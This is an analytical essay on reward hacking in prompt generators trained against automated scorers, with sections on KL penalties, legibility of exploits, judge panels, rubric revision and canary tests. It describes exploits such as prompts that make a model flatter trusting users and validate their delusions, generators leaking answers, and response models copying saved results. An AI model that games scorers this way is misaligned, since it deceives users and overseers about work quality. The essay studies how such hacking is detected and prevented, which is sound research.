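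Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Moving a small share $\varepsilon$ of the probability to responses with errors above $t$ raises the average score by roughly $\varepsilon t$ or more, but the KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon \log t^2$. With $t = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score rises by at least about 100 and the KL divergence is less than 0.19 nats. With $t$ at a million and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001, the score rises by about 1,000 and the divergence is less than 0.03 nats. The gain can keep growing while the divergence shrinks, so no fixed $\beta$ is large enough to prevent reward hacking in this case.

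If the chance of a large error falls exponentially instead, as $e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about $\varepsilon t$ and grows in proportion to the gain. A large enough $\beta$ then makes the penalty exceed the gain. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of some existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result applies more to scorers that could exist than to current ones.

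The argument applies only weakly to most of the prompt generators in this field, because a reward based on accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. It is more relevant to unbounded rewards, such as the $-\log(1-r)$ that Perez and colleagues used for red teaming. Designers can also cap the score, but a cap doesn't prevent reward hacking in general, since the exploit in the table above took over with a score that never exceeded 1.

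### What the published systems did

The table lists the KL settings of seven trained generators. The RaFe entry is for the version trained with live scores, though RaFe also has versions that learn from stored pairs or labels.

| System | Source of the reward | KL penalty | Published comparison of KL settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRewrite, Kong and colleagues | Task performance | Yes, weight not given in the main text | None in the main text |
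| Promptist, Hao and colleagues | Aesthetic and relevance models | Weight 0.2 | None known |
| RaFe, Mao and colleagues | Relevance model for search results | Weight 0.2 | None |
| StablePrompt, Kwon and colleagues | Accuracy or word overlap | Distance from a moving reference | Three references, but no run without KL |
| PRL, Batorski and colleagues | Format and task performance | Weight 0.04 | None |
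| Advisor Models, Asawa and colleagues | Verifiers, a judge and formulas | Not stated | None |
| RLPE, Singhal and colleagues | Verifier | Zero | None in the main text |

The weights aren't comparable, for the reasons of scale given above. They also don't look carefully tuned. Mao and colleagues, for example, call their 0.2 a default.

Kong and colleagues come closest to reporting a benefit from the KL penalty. They note that PRewrite, unlike RLPrompt, always produced readable prompts, and they credit both the penalty and their use of a more capable language model as the generator. Because the two methods differ in both ways, the comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed. RLPE's generator also wrote ordinary English without a penalty, but its run was short, while Kong and colleagues trained until results on the development set stopped improving.

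Readability doesn't rule out reward hacking either. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, PRewrite turned "Answer the question" into a longer prompt that asks for a direct answer of at most 15 words with no explanation. The metric was exact match, which gives no credit to a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Performance rose from 24.1% to 30.2%, and some of the gain may come from answers that fit the metric better. The prompt is sensible if users want short answers, but if they don't, a KL penalty would do little to prevent it because the prompt is written in ordinary English.

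A readable prompt can also work for reasons that aren't obvious. For GSM8K, a set of school math problems, PRewrite produced "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." No solution exists yet when the response model reads this prompt. Kong and colleagues suggest that it works because it presupposes a worked solution, which the model then writes.

A KL penalty may not prevent answer leakage either. A language model asked for advice on a problem may well start solving it, so the reference probability of such advice needn't be low. An earlier version of Asawa and colleagues' paper reports that on tax and mathematics problems the generator often solved the whole problem in its advice, and the response model repeated the solution or changed it slightly. In the Kalamang task, the advice offered several full translations to choose from, which supports the earlier suspicion that the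 small generator did much of the translating. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising" and don't consider it necessarily undesirable. It is unclear whether a KL penalty was active.

### What RaFe's results say about over-optimisation

RaFe offers a partial check because its reward and its test measure different things. During training, a *reranker*, a model that rates how relevant a document is to a question, scores the documents that each rewritten query retrieves, and the average score is the reward. In the tests, a large language model answers questions from the retrieved documents, and Mao and colleagues count the correct answers.

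On four sets of English questions, the system answered an average of 0.8 percentage points more questions correctly with the rewriter trained on live scores and a KL penalty than with one trained only to imitate examples. This suggests that the rewriter learned something more useful than how to raise the reranker's scores. But replacing the user's question with its rewrite gave almost exactly the same average accuracy as leaving the question unchanged. Results were better when the system searched with both the original question and the rewrites, then reranked everything it found.

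These figures show no sign of severe over-optimisation after 1,000 training steps. But all of these runs used the same KL penalty, so the figures don't show that the penalty prevented it. Mao and colleagues also don't plot the reranker's score against answer accuracy during training, which would show whether the two had begun to diverge.

### A reference that moves

StablePrompt is the only one of the seven systems with a published experiment on the KL penalty itself. Its generator reads a few examples of a task and writes an instruction for a frozen response model. Kwon and colleagues argue that a fixed reference model is poorly suited to training such a generator. Staying near the starting model makes sense for a general assistant, which has to keep its broad language skills, but a prompt generator only needs to find one good prompt, and the best one may be far from anything the starting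 model would write.

They therefore measure the divergence from an *anchor*, a saved copy of the generator that they update during training. Every five steps, the program compares the current generator with the anchor. If the current one performs better by more than a set threshold, it becomes the new anchor. If it performs much worse, the program discards it and returns to the anchor. Otherwise both stay as they are.

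Kwon and colleagues compared this with two alternatives, one that penalised distance from the generator one step earlier and one that penalised distance from a fixed reference. They used six classification tasks, with Gemma-7B as both generator and response model, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Task | Previous step | Fixed reference | Moving anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.5 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
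| MRPC | 65.9 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| RTE | 80.2 | 80.3 | 81.5 |
| QNLI | 70.2 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| MNLI | 66.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| SNLI | 69.5 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Average as published | 73.3 | 74.2 | 76.4 |

The published averages for the two alternatives seem to be wrong. The six task scores average 73.9 for the previous-step version and 75.0 for the fixed reference. This makes the anchor's lead over the fixed reference 1.4 points rather than 2.2, and nearly half of it comes from SNLI. For each run, Kwon and colleagues tested the five prompts with the highest training rewards and reported the best test result, which raises all the scores somewhat.

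A fixed reference may well have restricted the search on MNLI, where it did worst. But it did best on QNLI, so the evidence that it generally limits prompt generators is fairly weak. The experiment doesn't show how the choice of reference affects reward hacking, because all three versions include some KL term and the experiment measured accuracy on correctly labelled test questions.

In theory, a moving reference should make hacking easier. The earlier exploit had a reference probability of 0.001, and training to the optimum with a $\beta$ of 0.1 raises its use to 5%. If that generator becomes the new reference, training to the optimum again multiplies the odds by the same factor of 55, and use rises to 75%. A third round raises it to 99.4%. In general, $k$ rounds at weight $\beta$ give the same result as one round at weight $\beta/k$, so five rounds at 0.1 are equivalent to a penalty of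 weight 0.02 with a fixed reference.

The anchor moves only after performance has improved, which protects against random drift and unstable training. But if the same flawed scorer measures performance, an exploit will count as an improvement, and once the anchor moves, the KL penalty will no longer discourage it. A safer version would move the anchor only when a separate measure of quality also improves. The check also needs enough data. These tasks had only 32 or 48 training examples and the same number for development, so one extra correct answer changes accuracy by two or three percentage points.

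### Evidence from models that write their own answers

Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty when they measured the standard over-optimisation curves. With a penalty, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given distance from its starting point, but not a measurably higher gold score. Training settled at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against distance, so the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. If it holds for prompt generators, a designer with a good outside measure of quality could get much the same benefit by stopping training when that measure peaks.

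The calculation about moving references also helps explain why a KL penalty didn't stop Cetin and colleagues' teacher models from copying out solutions. Their reference moved often, so the penalty would have had little long-run effect.

Other methods limit the size of each training update without measuring total drift. PRL, RaFe and StablePrompt use *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in a single update. This prevents sudden jumps, but small changes compound. At 20% per update, a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to nearly 1 in 38 updates.

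*Gradient regularisation*, proposed in February 2026 as a remedy for reward hacking, penalises large gradients during training. This is meant to steer the model towards solutions where small changes in its weights make little difference to the reward, on the theory that reward models are more accurate there. It did better than a KL penalty in tests on models that write their own answers. It acts only on the model being trained, so it could in principle work for a prompt generator with a private response model. None of the seven systems in the table uses it.

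A paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 reports much larger effects from a method called *prompt KL*, with hacking rates below 3% where they otherwise reached as much as 100%. The method limits how far training changes the response model's predictions as it reads the prompt, not how far a generator's prompts drift. If the response model is frozen, its predictions don't change, so the penalty is always zero and has no effect. One could apply the same constraint to the generator as it reads its own instructions, but that would be a new method and would need its own tests. The generator could still learn to write an exploit without any change in how it reads its instructions.

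## What other safeguards have been tried, and how well do they work?

A person reading the prompts can reject one bad instruction and keep the rest, which a KL penalty cannot do. This works because a prompt generator can influence a frozen response model only through text.

### Reading the prompts

Biddulph and Carroll (*Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, updated June 2026) tested how much reading the prompts reveals. Their prompts came from GEPA, a tool that searches for better prompts without training the model that writes them. GEPA can revise any prompt that does best on at least one training problem, even if another prompt has a higher average score (*GEPA*, 2025).

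Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with deliberately faulty rewards:

- **Hinted MMLU** uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Half of them include a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly elsewhere.
- **Targeted Sycophancy** simulates users with false or speculative beliefs, and gives the response model notes on their past conversations. The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI advice uncritically and correcting those who check it.
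- **Word Chain** asks for a chain of words linked by common phrases, such as "rock and roll" followed by "roll the dice", and then for a critique of the chain. The judge reads the critique, so admitting to a weak link can cost points.

They also trained models by reinforcement learning in the same environments and compared them with GEPA at similar rates of hacking. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' reasoning before each answer mentioned it. When GEPA's prompts caused frequent hacking, a significant majority of them described the exploit. The trained models' reasoning mentioned it less consistently in all three environments.

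One sycophancy prompt tells the response model to search the notes for signs of trust or scepticism, such as whether the user consults professionals or follows advice "as-is". The model is then to debunk the user's suspicions if the user is sceptical and validate them if the user is trusting. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share a user's delusion, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

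This comparison favours GEPA because Biddulph and Carroll picked tasks where a model can hack without reasoning about it in writing. Hacking a coding test usually takes some planning, so a trained model's reasoning might reveal more there.

### Deleting the offending instructions

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the parts of each prompt that described an exploit, a step they call *prompt sanitisation*. The proxy score generally fell, the true reward rose and hacking became less common. A shortened version of the sycophancy prompt lost its rules for sorting users and validating believers, but kept the advice to say that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychological explanations and make professional-sounding recommendations. Few of the safeguards in this section have such direct evidence of an effect on hacking.

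Deletion sometimes left phrases that still caused some hacking. In Hinted MMLU, the hint can be a fake program that appears to grade the answer. A prompt that called the response model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the program's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use jargon like "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model validate delusions. A reviewer could easily miss these phrases because neither mentions cheating. Measuring the hacking rate again after deletion is safer than relying on a review of the edited text.

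If the response model already uses an exploit unprompted, the prompt also doesn't need to mention it. In an early version of Word Chain, the response model often left out the critique even before any optimisation, although the task asked for "a ruthlessly critical eye". Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. Designers can check for this problem by measuring how often the response model hacks when given a plain prompt.

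In two of the three environments, no GEPA prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, so reinforcement learning could still find an exploit even if GEPA's prompt contains none. Giving GEPA examples of a trained model's work closed part of the reward gap.

The main uncertainty is whether any of this applies to a trained prompt generator. GEPA asks an ordinary language model to write instructions, so they come out in clear English. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect such a model to write unreadable prompts unless someone trains it to. But they also suggest improving the model with reinforcement learning, which would make it a trained prompt generator. That training might lead to unreadable prompts even if it doesn't aim for them, as happened with RLPrompt, whose reward merely ignored readability. More recent generators have kept to ordinary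 English, but nobody seems to have repeated the legibility comparison with one.

If the generator writes a new prompt for every input and 1% of those prompts contain an exploit, a reviewer has to read about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit, and may still not recognise it.

### Several judges instead of one

Designers can also try to remove the flaw from the scorer. Suppose one judge in a panel of three adds 0.3 points for a confident tone. Averaging the three scores cuts the bonus to 0.1. Taking the lowest score removes it, provided the judges otherwise agree, but lets one judge's unfairly low score decide the result.

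Panels help less when the judges make the same mistakes. If each of $k$ judges has errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

Averaging the scores of three judges with unrelated errors reduces the typical error by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only 18%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 29%. Averaging may protect even less against hacking, because training favours prompts that exploit the errors the judges share.

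Wahi notes that researchers have studied ensembles of reward models as a remedy for over-optimisation, but that their effect inside a prompt-search loop is still an open question. *Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several judges in prompt search, but its stated motivation is the trade-off between the quality of the feedback and the computing it requires. The case for using panels of judges with prompt generators therefore rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

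### Judges that change during training

Another approach is to revise the judge's rubric (its scoring criteria) as training reveals the rubric's flaws. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Meta Policy Optimization, in which one model rewrites the judge's instructions while the judge scores another model in training. The resulting models did as well as or better than models trained with carefully handwritten judge instructions, but this is mainly evidence about performance rather than hacking.

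*CARE* (2026) distinguishes between rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding a criterion for an exploit that no existing one covers. It defines an exploit by comparing a response with an anchor response that has a similar score but is much better. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a research system that adds negative rules whenever training uncovers a new hack. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training.

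All of these train models that write their own answers. Revising the rubric should work much the same way for a prompt generator, since the judge still reads only responses, but this seems untested.

A changing judge also makes the training score harder to interpret. If the rubric gets stricter, the score can fall while the answers improve. The designers therefore need a separate judge that stays fixed. *MetaRubric* (2026) used a panel of three stronger judges on separate test questions to evaluate a system that adapts its rubric during training.

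*MetaRubric* also describes a useful check, which is to delete the part of a response that supposedly earned a point and ask the judge again. Sometimes the judge still awards the point, so the award didn't depend on the deleted text. Such errors can reverse whether training reinforces a response. Suppose four responses score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, and the last got 0.2 of its score for content it doesn't contain. Its score is above the average of 0.525, so GRPO makes it more likely. Without the false award, it would score 0.4, below the new average of 0.475, and GRPO would make it less likely.

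*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some rubric criteria at each training step. To measure hacking, it grades the model's responses every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. If a judge always scores too high by the same amount, that doesn't affect how the gap changes. But the gap can also grow if the stronger judge wrongly penalizes a feature that training makes more common.

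It isn't obvious why criterion dropout should help. Suppose a stock phrase wrongly gets credit for two of ten equally weighted criteria, which adds 0.2 to the score. If each step uses five of the ten at random, the phrase adds 0, 0.2 or 0.4, but still 0.2 on average. Any benefit probably comes from making the reward for the phrase less consistent. Dropout wouldn't stop a judge from giving extra credit for tone on every criterion.

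*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a commercial prompt-search project struggled to improve a judge by rewriting its rubric. The judge rated code, and its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 46.3% of 54 repositories. Four rounds of stricter definitions, score caps and checking steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement then rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric's wording unchanged.

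The paper concludes that constraining a judge works better than advising it. This is plausible, but the final result was only three repositories better than the original, and a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 repositories. The experiment also measured agreement with these ratings, not resistance to hacking. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that designers should measure how reliable a judge is in training by testing it on the responses that training produces.

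### Limiting what each model sees

In PrefPO, Singhal and colleagues show the judge two outputs but not the prompts behind them, so that it evaluates each prompt only by its output. Most prompt generators are already evaluated this way, so hiding the prompts doesn't prevent the exploits of judges described earlier.

PrefPO hides much less from the model that rewrites the prompts. That model receives the judge's whole message history, including the scoring criteria and feedback. This history helps the model make useful changes, but it also reveals exactly what the judge rewards. Singhal and colleagues didn't test PrefPO without either arrangement, so the effects of these arrangements on hacking are unknown.

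In the commercial project, the models that diagnose failures and propose changes receive only training cases and can't open files or run programs. The program that runs the search sets aside some test cases at the start and reads only the overall pass rate on them.

On the largest task, which had 100 cases, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The paper presents this as its one defensible claim that an improvement generalised. But the gain on the hidden set was only two cases, and repeating a test often changed the result by one. Seven of the ten tasks had fewer than 20 cases, so they had no hidden set. Hidden cases also can't expose a flaw in the judge, because the same judge marks them.

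The project has much stronger evidence about removing access to the answers. Response models scored 100% on all six tasks examined when they could find saved results, and between 35.3% and 88.9% after the project removed their file tools and deleted the saved results. This clearly stopped the copying, although some of the fall may have another cause. In one run without tools, for example, four cases timed out because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file.

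### Restricting the form of the prompt

The minimal-change version of PrefPO had a slightly lower rate of prompts flagged for hacking (31% against 37%), but the share of prompts that passed all 20 attempts also fell, from 82.4% to 75.7%, a drop of ten prompts out of 148. Both differences are small enough to be partly due to chance.

The commercial project limits each round to two edited instructions and one new example. However, a single edit can still replace a large block of text, and a prompt could gain five examples over five rounds, which is a lot when a task has only 17 cases. The project therefore also requires new examples to use invented names and state a general principle, and a reviewing model rejects long passages copied from a training case. These rules are sensible precautions against memorisation, but the project didn't compare runs with and without them.

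Format checks catch a narrower kind of failure. One revised prompt called for a list where the scoring program expected a different structure, so the program crashed on correct answers. The project now applies each change provisionally and rejects it if the prompt no longer loads properly or its declared output format has changed. This protects the scores from format errors, but a correctly formatted prompt can still exploit the judge.

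In one version of Advisor Models, the response model answers first and the generator comments on that attempt. This gives the generator less reason to solve the whole problem itself, but it can still write the correct answer in its comments. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how much this version reduces copying. The first attempts do make copying easier to detect. If the response model often switches to an answer that appears word for word in the advice, the generator is probably solving many of the problems itself.

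### Deciding which changes to keep

A safeguard can also block a prompt after the generator has written it. The commercial project first runs simple mechanical checks on each proposed change, including the limits on edits and a search for instructions to read files or run commands. A reviewing language model then reads the change, but it can't overrule a mechanical rejection. Finally, the program tests the new prompt and restores the old one if the pass rate on the training cases falls.

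The paper counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds and says that each one prevented a bad change. The details suggest a smaller number:

- Six were changes that lowered the pass rate when tested. The reviewing model had approved all six, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.
- Three were instructions to read files or run commands.
- Two broke the limit on new examples. The model proposing them had followed its own instructions, which allowed three examples while the check allowed one.
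- One was the placeholder prompt from the early prototype. A person caught that prompt after the automatic selection had chosen it.
- One was the impossible test case that revealed the copying of saved answers, apparently by accident.

Only the three instructions about files and commands are clear cases of a mechanical check stopping a possible exploit in advance. The six reversals are also useful, but they caught changes that lowered the score, whereas reward hacking raises it. The preamble full of terms the judge rewards could have passed every mechanical check and the final test. The reviewing model might have rejected it, but that model is also a judge. A rejected change gets up to three attempts, and the model that proposes changes retains the reviewer's objections, so it may learn what the reviewer accepts.

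The accidental impossible case led to a deliberate safeguard called a *canary*. This is a test case whose official answer no honest analysis would produce, such as an answer that treats an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. A response model that passes it has probably seen the answer, so canaries can reveal leaks through routes nobody thought to block.

If a prompt generator sees the correct answers, as RLPE's does, its designers could add a canary by giving one training question a false answer and leaving that question out of the reward. If the response model then gives the false answer, the generator has probably copied it into the prompt. The canary could miss a generator that copies only some answers, and it wouldn't detect an exploit such as a confident tone, which doesn't depend on knowing the answers.

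No one yet knows how well canaries work in general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI plans to use these problems to test several safeguards, including canaries. Its canaries are problems that are easy to hack, rather than impossible to pass honestly.

Skipping careful review saves very little compute. In the project's 100-case run, proposing and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while testing it took about 45 million. Even ten times as much review would have added about 0.3% to the run's total token use.

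### A worked diagnosis

The following example and its figures are invented. Designers train a generator against one judge, then compare its prompts with the untrained generator's on new inputs. Each score is the percentage of responses that the judge or the human raters accept.

| Who rates the responses | Response model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Original | +20 points |
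| Second judge | Original | +4 points |
| Human raters | Original | 0 points |
| Training judge | Second model, same prompts | −3 points |

The inputs are new, so memorised training cases can't explain the 20-point gain. The two judges rate the same responses, so the 16-point difference between them must come from the judges. The training judge may overrate something the generator has learned to elicit. But this comparison alone can't rule out a real improvement in the answers that the second judge failed to detect.

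The human ratings make a large improvement unlikely. They also suggest, with much less certainty, that the second judge's four points reflect an error that both judges share. If people rated 200 responses from before training and 200 from after, and accepted about half, the margin of error on the change would be about ten points either way. Reducing it to four points would take about 1,200 responses from each period. People can also miss faults, such as a subtle error in a proof.

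The last row keeps the prompts and the judge the same and changes only the response model. The score fell, which suggests that the exploit depends on how the original model responds to these prompts. If the generator had only learned to ask for a confident tone, the second model would probably have followed that instruction, and its score would have risen too. The fall doesn't show that the second model's answers got worse, because the judge that scored them is probably unreliable.

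To find out, people would have to rate the second model's answers as well. If their ratings were accurate and also showed a three-point fall, the original 20-point gain would split into −3 points of general improvement, +3 points specific to the original model and +20 points of scorer error.

These measurements don't identify the exploit, but the designers could look for it by reading the highest-scoring prompts, deleting a suspicious instruction and running the tests again. If the gain in the training judge's score fell from 20 points to 5 while the human ratings stayed the same, that instruction would account for about 15 points of undeserved gain. If nothing changed, the cause could be a phrase that looked harmless.
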